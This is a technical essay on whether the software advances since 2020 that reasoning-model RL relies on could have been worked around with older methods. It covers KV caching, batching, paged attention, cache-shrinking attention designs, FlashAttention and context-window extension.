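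IMPALA addressed a similar problem in training agents to play games. In an earlier method, a GPU chose actions for a whole batch of games at once, so each step took as long as the slowest game. IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as a popular method running on a single machine. It corrected for policy lag with the same ratio of new to old probabilities that reasoning RL uses, capped to keep training stable. The paper cites asynchronous systems going back to 2015.

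By November 2020, the approach was in use for much harder games. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a multiplayer battle game system with separate components for playing, GPU inference, learning and storing experience. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a similar split for StarCraft II. OpenAI had also done RL at this scale, using 1,920 GPUs for the final version of its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five.

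However, the larger of the two models in the IMPALA experiments had only 1.6 million parameters, about one hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so sending new weights to the actors was trivial. Sending a language model's weights takes longer but is still practical. Gao and colleagues measured 30 seconds to send the 61 GB of a 32-billion-parameter model between clusters over an ordinary network connection. At that rate, sending GPT-3's 350 GB (at 2 bytes per weight) would take about three minutes, compared with the 15 to 20 minutes that Zhang and colleagues give for one rollout phase of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

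A team in 2020 could have had much of the benefit of asynchronous RL with methods that were already public. The modified PPO formula that lets AReaL tolerate long lags was not yet available, as it comes from a 2022 paper on RL for games. But a lag of one step did not need it, and in Fu and colleagues' tests that lag roughly doubled training throughput, from 129,000 to 269,000 tokens per second.

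## What batching and KV-cache management gained

An old software stack would have slowed reasoning RL mainly by generating tokens more slowly. Engineers have since sped up generation by scheduling batches better, wasting less of the memory that holds KV caches, and designing models with smaller caches. Most published speed-ups come from serving chatbots, where users are waiting for answers, so they don't translate directly to RL.

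### KV caching before 2020

KV caching was routine before GPT-3. *fairseq* (2019) describes an open-source toolkit from Facebook for translation and other text generation. The toolkit stored the states of earlier tokens and reused them, which made generation up to about ten times faster than recomputing everything. In November 2019, Shazeer's *Fast Transformer Decoding* included code in which each decoding step takes the stored keys and values as input, adds those of the new token and returns the result for the next step. By June 2021, *FastSeq* (Yan, Hu and colleagues) described keys and values as "usually cached".

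The KV cache helps more as outputs get longer. When Yan and colleagues turned the cache off for a summarisation model on a V100, throughput fell by only a quarter, from 2.4 summaries per second to 1.8. Their summaries were about 50 tokens long, much shorter than a reasoning rollout.

Early caches were inefficient, however. Both Shazeer's code and the formula that Yan and colleagues give join the new entries to the old cache at every step, which usually means copying the whole cache. For his speed tests, Shazeer had to use fixed-shape arrays, so he padded every cache to its full length of 128 tokens from the start, which made every step take as long as the final one.

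Yan and colleagues also found that over 80% of a standard summarisation model's generation time went to tasks other than running the model. They rewrote the code for these tasks and made seven models about 4 to 9 times faster. Much of the overhead came from features such as beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and reorders their caches at every step, and a rule that stops the model from repeating phrases. RL needs neither, because it samples each rollout independently, so these speedups are weak evidence that software from 2020 was too slow for reasoning RL.

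### Static and continuous batching

In static batching, the GPU starts a group of sequences together and begins the next group only when the longest has finished. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a group stop after 1,000 tokens and the other runs to 8,000. The group takes 8,000 decoding steps with eight slots each, or 64,000 slots in total. The rollouts fill 7 × 1,000 + 8,000 = 15,000 of them, or 23%.

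All of the waste in static batching comes from differences in length among the eight rollouts. Such differences are typical of reasoning RL and appear in the batch that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Grouping rollouts of similar length would reduce the waste, but nobody knows how long a rollout will be until the model has written it. *LLM Inference Serving* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to predict the length. In one, the language model estimates the length of its answer before writing it, and in the other, a small separate model does. Li and colleagues consider both less practical than continuous batching because they rely so heavily on the predictor.

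Orca solved the problem in 2022 by making scheduling decisions after every token. When a sequence finishes, the engine replaces it with a waiting one, so a new sequence waits for one decoding step instead of for a whole group to finish. This requires attention code that can process sequences of different lengths together without padding. Kwon and colleagues mention a forerunner, cellular batching, published in 2018 for an older type of network. Continuous batching, as Orca's method is now known, was standard in the main inference engines by 2024, according to Li and colleagues.

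For 64 rollouts in the same proportions, 56 short and 8 long, static batching takes 8 × 8,000 = 64,000 steps if each group has one long rollout. The rollouts contain 120,000 tokens, so eight slots that were always full would need 15,000 steps. Continuous batching comes close to this if the long rollouts start early. In the worst case, one long rollout starts after all the others have finished, and the total is 22,000 steps. Continuous batching therefore needs 2.9 to 4.3 times fewer steps here.

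The gain in time is usually smaller than the gain in steps, because a step with one active rollout reads one KV cache instead of eight and so runs faster. This speedup requires software that drops finished rollouts from the batch. Simple software keeps them in and processes padding until the group ends.

### Paged attention

Continuous batching keeps the slots full, but the number of slots still depends on how many KV caches fit in memory. Before vLLM, engines stored each sequence's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because the sequence's final length wasn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for the maximum length.

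Suppose a system reserves cache space for a maximum of 2,048 tokens and the sequence stops after 500. The space for the other 1,548 stays empty. Even the space for the 500 is mostly empty at first, because the cache grows by one token per step. If the reservations differ in size, there are also gaps between them that are too small to use. Kwon and colleagues found that, with all this waste combined, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in earlier systems held data for actual tokens.

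Their solution, paged attention, borrows from the way operating systems manage a computer's memory:

1. **Blocks.** When vLLM starts, it divides the memory for caches into equal blocks. By default, each block holds the keys and values of 16 tokens, which take about 8.4 MB for Llama-2 7B.
2. **Block table.** The blocks of one sequence can be anywhere in memory. For each sequence, vLLM keeps a table that records which block holds tokens 1 to 16, which holds tokens 17 to 32, and so on. The attention code uses this table to find the keys and values.
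3. **Allocation on demand.** A prompt of 122 tokens gets eight blocks, which leaves six free places in the last one. The sequence receives another block only when that one is full, so it never leaves more than part of a block unused.
4. **Sharing.** If the model writes several responses to one prompt, their tables can point to the same blocks for the prompt. When one response needs to write into a shared block, vLLM first makes a copy of that block.
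5. **Preemption.** If the blocks run out, vLLM pauses the sequences that arrived last and frees all their blocks. It either copies the caches to the computer's ordinary memory or discards them and computes them again later. Recomputing is much faster than the original decoding because the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process them in parallel like a prompt.

Preemption is especially relevant to RL because the rollouts in a round start at about the same time, so their caches grow together. The evictions that Qin and colleagues observed occur when an engine begins with many rollouts and later runs out of memory.

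Sharing a prompt's cache among rollouts matters less. With DeepSeek's 16 rollouts per problem and 122-token prompts, storing each prompt once instead of 16 times saves 1,830 tokens of cache, which is under 3% of the total if the rollouts average 4,000 tokens. Kwon and colleagues measured savings of 16% to 31% for several responses to one prompt, but they used chatbot conversations, which have much longer prompts. Sharing was also not new in 2023. Yan and colleagues had already shared a prompt's cache among the candidates in beam search, which cut the cache of their summarisation model from 6.3 GB to 1.8 GB.

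In tests by Kwon and colleagues, looking up blocks made the attention operation 20% to 26% slower than in FasterTransformer, an Nvidia engine. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoided this slowdown by giving each cache one unbroken range of addresses and having the GPU assign physical memory to it only as needed. Its serving throughput was up to 1.23 times that of paged versions of fast attention code. The important advance was therefore allocating memory on demand, which paging is one way to do.

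### How much faster vLLM was

Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on A100 GPUs with Meta's OPT models, which have 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters. They compared it with FasterTransformer and with their own versions of Orca, because Orca's code was not public. The table gives their results for requests based on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Baseline | How the baseline manages batches and memory | Request rate vLLM could sustain, relative to the baseline |
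|---|---|---|
| FasterTransformer | Starts requests in groups and reserves the maximum length | Up to 22 times |
| Orca (Max) | Continuous batching, reserving the maximum length | 2.7 to 8 times |
| Orca (Oracle) | Continuous batching, reserving the exact final length, which a real system could not know | 1.7 to 2.7 times |

The paper reports a main gain of 2 to 4 times. Its comparison with Orca (Oracle) shows that reserving cache space in advance wastes memory even when the final length is known, because a growing cache fills only about half of its reserved space on average.

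vLLM's gain was larger where memory was scarce. The 13-billion-parameter model used 26 GB of a 40 GB GPU, leaving 12 GB for caches, enough for seven full reservations of 2,048 tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model ran on four such GPUs, which together had room for only four reservations. The 175-billion-parameter model ran on a machine with 264 GB of cache memory. With that much memory and short requests, vLLM had a much smaller advantage over the versions of Orca that reserved less space.

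In these tests, requests arrived at random times, and Kwon and colleagues measured the highest arrival rate at which the average delay per token stayed low. This differs from RL throughput because it penalises an engine that starts requests in groups, where a request that arrives just after a group has started must wait for the whole group to finish. The wait doesn't matter to an RL trainer as long as the GPU is busy, so the 22-fold gain over FasterTransformer probably overstates what a trainer would gain. On the other hand, rollouts tend to be longer and vary more in length than chatbot replies, which makes static batching waste more slots.

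### Models with smaller caches

According to Singh, paging addresses memory capacity rather than bandwidth. Changing the model's attention mechanism can reduce both the memory its caches take up and the data the GPU reads at each step.

Shazeer explained the problem in 2019 by estimating how many numbers a GPU reads from memory for each arithmetic operation. For sequences of length *n*, a model of width *d* (the size of the vector that represents each token) and a batch of *b* sequences, the ratio is roughly

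*n*/*d* + 1/*b*

Batching reduces the 1/*b* term, which comes from reading the weights, but not the *n*/*d* term, which comes from reading the caches. For GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, the *n*/*d* term is about 0.17 at the full 2,048 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096, it reaches 1 at 4,096 tokens. Batching therefore helps least with long rollouts from small models.

Shazeer's solution is **multi-query attention**, in which all the query heads in a layer share a single KV head. With *h* heads, this divides the cache and the *n*/*d* term by *h*. Shazeer tested it on a translation model with eight heads, decoding 1,024 sentences at once on one Google TPU. The decoder's time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell from 27.7 to 27.5. Giving the model fewer heads instead reduced quality more. The test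 measured throughput with a large batch and no waiting users, so it is closer to RL than the vLLM tests are.

Multi-query attention can make training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several mid-sized models with it from scratch. All of them had frequent spikes in training error and diverged when fine-tuned on long inputs.

**Grouped-query attention** is a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention, with one KV head for each group of query heads. The three designs were compared on T5-XXL, a large text model from Google, using quality scores averaged over seven tasks.

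| Attention in T5-XXL | Seconds per sample | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Ainslie and colleagues made the faster versions from the finished model by averaging the key and value weights within each group and continuing pretraining for 5% of the original steps. A laboratory with a good but slow model could therefore have converted it without another full pretraining run.

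**Latent attention**, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each token into one short vector per layer. Two learned matrices can expand this vector into the keys and values of all the heads, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead of the full keys and values, the cache holds the short vector and a small extra key that carries the token's position. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) reports that engineers usually merge the expansion with other steps of the calculation, which requires custom GPU code and a non-standard inference pipeline.

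Together, these changes make the cache much smaller. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 70,272 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1.

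| Model | Layers | Numbers stored per layer for each token | Cache per token at 16 bits | Cache for 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 24,576 | 4.72 MB | 9.7 GB |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 80 | 2,048 | 0.33 MB | 0.67 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 61 | 576 | 0.07 MB | 0.14 GB |

GPT-3's cache is 14.4 times the size of Llama 3 70B's. Grouped-query attention accounts for a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from Llama being a smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its cache is 1/67 the size.

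Shazeer published multi-query attention six months before the GPT-3 paper. With it, GPT-3's cache would have needed only 0.05 MB per token, less than DeepSeek-V3's, but the model's quality might have been lower and its training less stable. OpenAI would also have needed a reason to care about generation speed before pretraining began, or been willing to use extra compute to convert the model afterwards.

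### An estimate for RL

Memory bandwidth alone is enough to estimate how much these improvements help RL. In the earlier example, Llama-2 7B runs on an 80 GB A100 that reads 2 TB per second, with rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens. Suppose again that seven rollouts in eight stop at 1,000 tokens and the eighth runs to 8,000. With continuous batching, the cache of a running rollout then holds about 2,370 tokens on average, or 1.24 GB.

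| Software and model | Rollouts at once | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Static batching, with finished rollouts kept as padding | 15 | 160 |
| Static batching, with finished rollouts dropped | 15 | 400 |
| Continuous batching, with the full length reserved | 15 | 940 |
| Continuous batching and paged attention | 53 | 1,340 |
| The same, with 8 key-value heads instead of 32 | 214 | 5,370 |

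The static rows assume a group of 13 short rollouts and 2 long ones. Real systems would be slower in every row, because the estimate leaves out arithmetic, copying, scheduling, and the wait at the end of each round when only a few long rollouts are still running.

On these assumptions, the scheduling and memory improvements together raise throughput by a factor of 3.3 over careful static batching and about 8 over careless static batching. If rollouts take 90% of a training step on the newer software, steps on the older software would take about 3 to 7.5 times as long. The extra cost would be substantial, but a rich laboratory could have paid it.

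In this example, paged attention fits 3.5 times as many rollouts into memory but multiplies throughput by only 1.4, because each additional rollout brings another cache to read. The caches can take up five times as much memory as the weights, so filling the memory makes each step about six times as long as it would be if the GPU read only the weights. Cache reads added much less for the 13-billion-parameter model in the vLLM tests. Filling its 12 GB of cache memory could add at most 46% to the 26 GB of weights that the GPU had to read at every step. vLLM ran 4.3 times as many requests at once as Orca (Max), and nearly all of that increase became higher throughput.

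The gain from paged attention also depends on the maximum rollout length. DeepSeek at first allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens. If the engine reserved that much space for every rollout, only three would fit on the GPU in this example, and throughput would fall to about 350 tokens per second. Paged attention would then increase throughput by a factor of 3.8, even if the rollouts were no longer than before. A team without paged attention could have recovered part of this gain by starting with small reservations and moving each cache to a larger one whenever it filled up.

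Reducing the number of key-value heads has the largest effect in the table, a factor of 4, because it lets more rollouts fit in memory without increasing the data read at each step. With this change included, the old and new stacks differ by a factor of 13 to 33, a gap that would have seriously strained a laboratory's budget. However, a factor of 4 of that gap comes from the model's design rather than the software.

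With 15 rollouts running at once, each generates about 62 tokens per second, and with 53 each generates about 25, so an 8,000-token rollout takes over five minutes instead of about two. In RL, this slowdown only matters for the last rollouts of each round, which speed up as the others finish.

### Speculative decoding in RL

Speculative decoding, proposed in 2022, reduces the amount of data read from memory per token. A method that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch, using a rule that leaves the probabilities of its outputs unchanged. One pass over the weights and the cache can then yield several tokens for each sequence, whereas batching shares only the reading of the weights.

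Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to RL in *SRT*. During training, a model is often given the same problem many times and writes similar responses. Their system stores earlier rollouts for each problem in a tree. When the latest tokens of a new rollout match a path in the tree, the system uses the most frequent continuations as guesses for the next tokens. They built this into vLLM and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several RL methods, including GRPO (the method behind DeepSeek-R1) and DAPO (a later variant).

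| Seconds per training step | GRPO, generation | GRPO, whole step | DAPO, generation | DAPO, whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | 31.8 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 81.7 |
| With SuffixDecoding | 19.7 | 30.7 | 62.5 | 103 |
| With SRT | 15.4 | 26.2 | 31.5 | 68.7 |

SRT halved generation time with GRPO and made the whole training step 1.6 times faster. With DAPO, the step was only 1.2 times faster. SuffixDecoding, an earlier speculative decoding method that speeds up serving and was not designed for RL, also helped with GRPO but made generation with DAPO 42% slower.

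The test used a very small model, and the gains depend on problems repeating. In a run that uses each problem only once, the tree would start empty for each problem. Chang and colleagues suggest filling it in advance by having idle GPUs generate practice rollouts for upcoming problems, but they evaluated this only in simulation.

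## What FlashAttention changed in the update step

Continuous batching, paged attention and smaller caches speed up rollout generation. FlashAttention mainly speeds up the update step, where the GPU processes all the tokens of a finished rollout at once and the computation for attention grows with the square of the rollout's length.

### The size of the attention tables

GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and the usual implementation stores a full matrix of scores for every head. The table below gives the memory these scores need for one rollout in a model of that shape, at 2 bytes per score.

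| Rollout length | Tables for one layer | Tables for all 96 layers | One row per head, in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 0.8 GB | 77 GB | 0.4 MB |
| 8,192 tokens | 12.9 GB | 1.2 TB | 1.6 MB |
| 32,768 tokens | 206 GB | 19.8 TB | 6.3 MB |

The third column applies if the software keeps every layer's tables for the backward pass, which uses them to work out how to change the weights. Even one layer needs more memory than the second column lists, because the backward pass writes more tables of the same size. In a test by Dao and colleagues, one set of tables takes 4.3 GB, but PyTorch's standard attention used 17.0 GB, about four times as much. At that ratio, one GPT-3-sized layer would need about 52 GB at 8,192 tokens.

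GPT-3 itself needed less than this because OpenAI alternated ordinary attention layers with layers in which each token attends to only some of the others.

### How FlashAttention works

Each of an A100's 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times faster than the GPU's main memory. The usual implementation of attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. Most of the running time goes to these reads and writes rather than arithmetic.

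FlashAttention keeps the table out of main memory by computing it in tiles:

1. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens.
2. It loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values onto the chip, and computes that tile of the table there.
3. It turns the scores into weights, adds the weighted values to a running output, and discards the tile.

Softmax is hard to compute one tile at a time. It turns a row of scores into weights by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and the GPU doesn't have that sum until it has processed the last tile. FlashAttention keeps a running sum instead. It also subtracts the largest score so far from each score before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large score can be too big for the number format. When a later tile contains a larger score, FlashAttention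 rescales the running totals to match.

For example, suppose a token has scores of 2 and 1 in the first tile and 3 and 0 in the second, and the corresponding values are 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Stage | Largest score | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 2 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| Rescaled for the new largest score | 3 | 0.503 | 6.39 |
| After the second tile | 3 | 1.553 | 38.38 |

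Dividing 38.38 by 1.553 gives 24.71, the same answer as computing the whole row at once. The method is exact, apart from rounding.

In the backward pass, FlashAttention recomputes each tile of the attention matrix from the queries and keys instead of reading a saved copy, so it only has to keep the output and the softmax totals for each row. Recomputing adds arithmetic but saves much more time on memory traffic. For the attention in GPT-2 medium at 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues measured 13% more arithmetic, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and runtime fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

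For a text of *N* tokens, heads of size *d* and on-chip memory of size *M*, the number of main-memory accesses grows as follows:

standard attention: *N d* + *N*²

FlashAttention: *N*² *d*² / *M*

In both standard attention and FlashAttention, the number of accesses to the GPU's main memory grows with the square of the sequence length. FlashAttention needs up to nine times fewer accesses because *d*², the square of the attention head dimension, is much smaller than *M*, the size of the on-chip memory, on typical GPUs.

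### Speed, memory and length

The gains depend heavily on the baseline. All the tests in this table used A100 GPUs.

| Test | Baseline | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Training BERT-large, 512 tokens | 20.0 minutes (Nvidia's record-setting code) | 17.4 minutes |
| Training GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | 9.5 days (Hugging Face), 4.7 days (Megatron-LM) | 2.7 days |
| Training GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | 21.0 days (Hugging Face), 11.5 days (Megatron-LM) | 6.9 days |
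| Memory for one attention operation, 16 texts of 4,096 tokens | 17.0 GB (PyTorch) | 0.84 GB |
| Longest texts that ran in the same memory test | 4,096 tokens (PyTorch) | 65,536 tokens |

FlashAttention sped up BERT training only slightly because Nvidia already had fast attention code for texts of up to 512 tokens. Training with FlashAttention was about 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, a well-optimised training library, and 3 to 3.5 times as fast as with the widely used Hugging Face code.

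Dao and colleagues also used the speed to train on longer sequences. GPT-2 small with a 4,096-token window trained in 3.6 days, faster than Megatron-LM could train it with a quarter of the window, and it predicted unseen text better. With sequences of 16,000 tokens, they trained the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test of whether a line connects two points in an image.

### Later versions

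*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed of attention on the same A100s. The first version had reached only 25% to 40% of the chip's maximum calculating speed. The second does less of the arithmetic that GPUs are slow at, splits the rows of a long text's attention matrix among many processors, and reduces communication between groups of threads within each processor.

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) is for the H100, where version 2 reached only 35% of the maximum speed. It makes the chip load data, multiply matrices and compute exponentials at the same time instead of in turn. This made the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times faster than in version 2 and the backward pass 1.5 to 1.75 times faster.

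The latest numbered version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), is for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. PyTorch reports that version 3 did not work on them because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on. The bottleneck had also moved because, according to the project's page, the Blackwell B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but does not have more units for exponentials or more on-chip bandwidth. Improvements since then have been smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) gained 7.3% on average with a reworked version in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*.

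A laboratory with 2020 hardware could have run only the first two versions of FlashAttention, because versions 3 and 4 depend on features of newer chips.

### Why generation gains little

Decoding a token with a KV cache computes only one row of the quadratic attention table for each head. At 8,192 tokens, the rows for one layer of a GPT-3-sized model take 1.6 MB, while the model's KV cache takes about 39 GB. Reading that cache and the weights limits decoding speed, and FlashAttention doesn't reduce that reading. In 2024, Shah and colleagues still listed optimising for language-model inference as future work.

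Prompt processing uses the full table, but DeepSeek's mathematics problems averaged 122 tokens, and at that length one layer's tables take less than 3 MB.

FlashAttention helps generation when an engine has to rebuild a long cache, as vLLM does after it evicts an unfinished rollout and AReaL does whenever new weights arrive. But rebuilding needs no backward pass, so the engine can discard each layer's attention tables before starting the next layer.

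### Updating without FlashAttention

Without FlashAttention, a laboratory could still have reduced the memory needed by processing one rollout at a time and adding up the gradients before changing the weights, so that only one rollout's tables had to fit. It could also have split the heads between GPUs, which Dao and colleagues describe as typical for large models. With eight GPUs, each would hold 12 of GPT-3's 96 heads, and the memory for one layer at 8,192 tokens would fall from about 52 GB on one GPU to 6.4 GB on each.

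Storing tables for 96 layers is still a problem. **Gradient checkpointing**, published in 2016, solves it by saving only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The GPU therefore runs the forward pass roughly twice, which adds about a third to the arithmetic of an update.

OpenAI was using this method on V100s before GPT-3. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) report that recomputation alone let them train ordinary attention on sequences of 16,384 tokens, in networks with hundreds of layers. The models were tiny compared with GPT-3, and the largest with a reported size had only about 300 million parameters.

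Checkpointing doesn't shrink the attention tables of the layer a GPU is currently processing. At 32,768 tokens, each of the eight GPUs would need about 100 GB for the tables of its 12 heads, more memory than any GPU had in 2020.

**Chunked attention** removes this limit. In the simplest version, the software handles 1,024 queries at a time, so it holds only 1,024 rows of each table at once. Each GPU's share then falls from about 100 GB to 3.2 GB, provided the software also recomputes each chunk in the backward pass. The 2020 paper on Reformer, a more efficient type of transformer, had already split queries into chunks. Very small chunks slow the calculation badly, but chunks of this size slow it much less.

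Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, also split the keys and values into chunks, with a running softmax like FlashAttention's. They tested a single attention head on a Google TPU:

| Sequence length | Extra memory, standard attention | Extra memory, chunked | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128 MB | 41 MB | 30% slower |
| 16,384 | 2.0 GB | 64 MB | 35% slower |
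| 65,536 | Out of memory | 257 MB | No comparison possible |
| 1,048,576 | Out of memory | 4.0 GB | No comparison possible |

These figures include the backward pass. The result is again exact, and a translation model trained this way reached 62.69% accuracy, compared with 62.59% with standard attention.

Chunked attention uses less memory but doesn't reduce traffic to and from main memory. According to Dao and colleagues, it therefore runs about as fast as standard attention or slightly slower, while FlashAttention is 2 to 4 times faster. Rabe and Staats published their chunked method five months before FlashAttention.

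Sparse attention reduces both arithmetic and memory use, but it changes what the model computes. In Child and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, each token attends to its own block of 128 tokens and to 32 positions in each earlier block, which the network can use to summarise that block. The last token of a 12,288-token text therefore attends to about 3,200 tokens instead of all 12,288.

"Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers" compared sparse and ordinary attention on Wikipedia text at 12,288 tokens. The sparse model was 2.4 times faster per iteration and predicted the text slightly better, with 0.99 bits per byte against 1.00. A different sparse pattern was faster still, but clearly worse at 1.13. Because the pattern is part of the model, a laboratory would have had to choose it before pretraining or retrain the model to use it. Ordinary attention also ran at this length, on V100s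 in 2019.

### How much slower the update would have been

Dao's second paper has the most useful measurements because they cover whole training steps, not just attention. He trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on eight 80 GB A100s. The table gives the effective speed of each GPU in trillions of operations per second.

| Model and text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 |
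|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2,048 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 1.3 billion, 8,192 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
| 2.7 billion, 8,192 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

Training without FlashAttention was about 1.4 times slower than with FlashAttention-2 at GPT-3's window length. At 8,192 tokens, it still ran but was about 3 times slower.

Much larger models would lose less speed at the same length, because attention is a smaller part of their work. Dao counts the operations for one text as

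6 × length × parameters + 12 × layers × width × length²

where the second term is attention. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, attention is about a third of the total at 8,192 tokens. For a model of GPT-3's size it is only about a tenth, and it doesn't reach a third until about 32,768 tokens. The slowdown for such a model would therefore probably be well below threefold at 8,192 tokens and closer to threefold at 32,768.

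Chunking would add to this. Suppose the update took four times as long in total. If generating rollouts takes 90% of a training step and the update takes the rest, the step would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as long. If rollouts take 80%, it would take 1.6 times as long. The slowdown might be even smaller for labs that run the two stages on separate GPUs, since the update GPUs for Olmo 3 sat idle about three-quarters of the time.

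FlashAttention made the update step more efficient, but only by a modest factor. Standard attention code alone would have run out of memory on long rollouts, but combining checkpointing with chunked queries, both public by 2020, would have avoided this.

Without FlashAttention, the added compute time would have been greater in pretraining than in RL, because pretraining has no rollouts to generate and consists entirely of forward and backward passes. A threefold slowdown in those passes would triple the total compute time, and pretraining a large model usually takes far more compute than the update steps. FlashAttention may therefore have helped reasoning models more by reducing the compute needed to pretrain base models on long texts than by speeding up RL itself.

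## Whether reasoning needed longer context windows

DeepSeek's mathematics problems average 122 tokens, so a problem of that length would leave 1,926 tokens of GPT-3's 2,048-token window for the chain of thought and the answer. Lambert's claim that long-context models were a prerequisite for reasoning therefore depends on how many tokens a model needs to learn to reason and how hard it was to lengthen the window.

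### Why GPT-3 stopped at 2,048 tokens

The attention formula ignores the order of the earlier tokens, so a model needs another way to represent each token's position. GPT-3 uses learned position embeddings, a table with one row for each position in its window. Each row is a vector of 12,288 numbers that the model adds to the embedding of the token at that position. Pretraining sets these numbers along with the other weights.

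GPT-3's position-embedding table holds only 25 million of the model's 175 billion weights. A table for 32,768 positions would have had about 400 million, still under a quarter of 1% of the model. The difficulty is training the extra rows, which requires texts long enough to reach those positions.

Researchers were already extending such tables in 2020. That April, the Allen Institute for AI published Longformer, a model for long documents. Its developers took a trained model with 512 positions, copied the 512 rows eight times to cover 4,096 positions, and continued training. After 2,000 more steps, the extended model predicted missing words better than the original. Most tokens in Longformer attend only to nearby tokens, so the same method might have worked less well with full attention. Still, OpenAI could have given GPT-3 a longer table before pretraining or tried to extend it afterwards.

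### Rotary embeddings and window extension

Rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in April 2021, need no table. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotate the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, one pair contributes

|*q*| × |*k*| × cos(*φ* + (*m* − *n*) *θ*)

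to the attention score, where *φ* is the angle between the two arrows before rotation and *θ* is the rotation per position. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text.

Each pair rotates at its own speed. In a head with 128 numbers, as in Meta's Llama models, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns 0.0066 degrees and takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

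A model with rotary position embeddings can compute an attention score at any distance between tokens, but the score may be useless at distances that did not occur in training. If the training texts had 2,048 tokens, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions never turned more than 13.5 degrees. In a text of 8,192 tokens it turns up to 54 degrees, and the model's output quickly degrades.

Position interpolation, which researchers at Meta published in June 2023, solves this by scaling down the positions. To extend a window fourfold, the software divides every position by 4, so it treats token 8,000 as if it were at position 2,000. All the angles then fall within the range the model was trained on. Neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, since the fastest pair now turns only 14 degrees between them, but a short period of further training corrects most of this. The researchers extended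 Llama models from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768 in at most 1,000 training steps.

YaRN, published a few months later, squeezes the slow pairs fully, leaves the fast ones alone and partly squeezes those in between. This keeps neighbouring tokens distinct and needs even less training. YaRN extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to 128,000.

DeepSeek used YaRN on V3, the base model of R1. It pretrained V3 on sequences of only about 4,000 tokens, then lengthened the window to 32,000 and finally to 128,000. The extension took 119,000 GPU-hours, or 4.3% of the 2.79 million hours for the whole model, according to DeepSeek's technical report for V3. That is slightly more than the 101,000 GPU-hours that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the later training of R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone.

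So a laboratory can get a long window without pretraining on long texts throughout. If older attention code had tripled the cost of the extension stage, training V3 would have cost about 9% more in total. This weakens the case that FlashAttention was a precondition for long windows, at least for a laboratory that knew how to extend them. Few laboratories knew how before 2023, although the interpolation itself takes a line or two of code.

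### Windows and output limits, 2020 to 2024

The headline window of a commercial model can be much larger than the longest answer it will give. The table separates the two.

| Date | Model | Context window, in tokens | Separate limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | None, prompt and output share the window |
| February 2023 | Llama | 2,048 | None |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,096 | None |
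| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a larger version | None |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 4,096 | None |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128,000 | 4,096 at launch |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | None |
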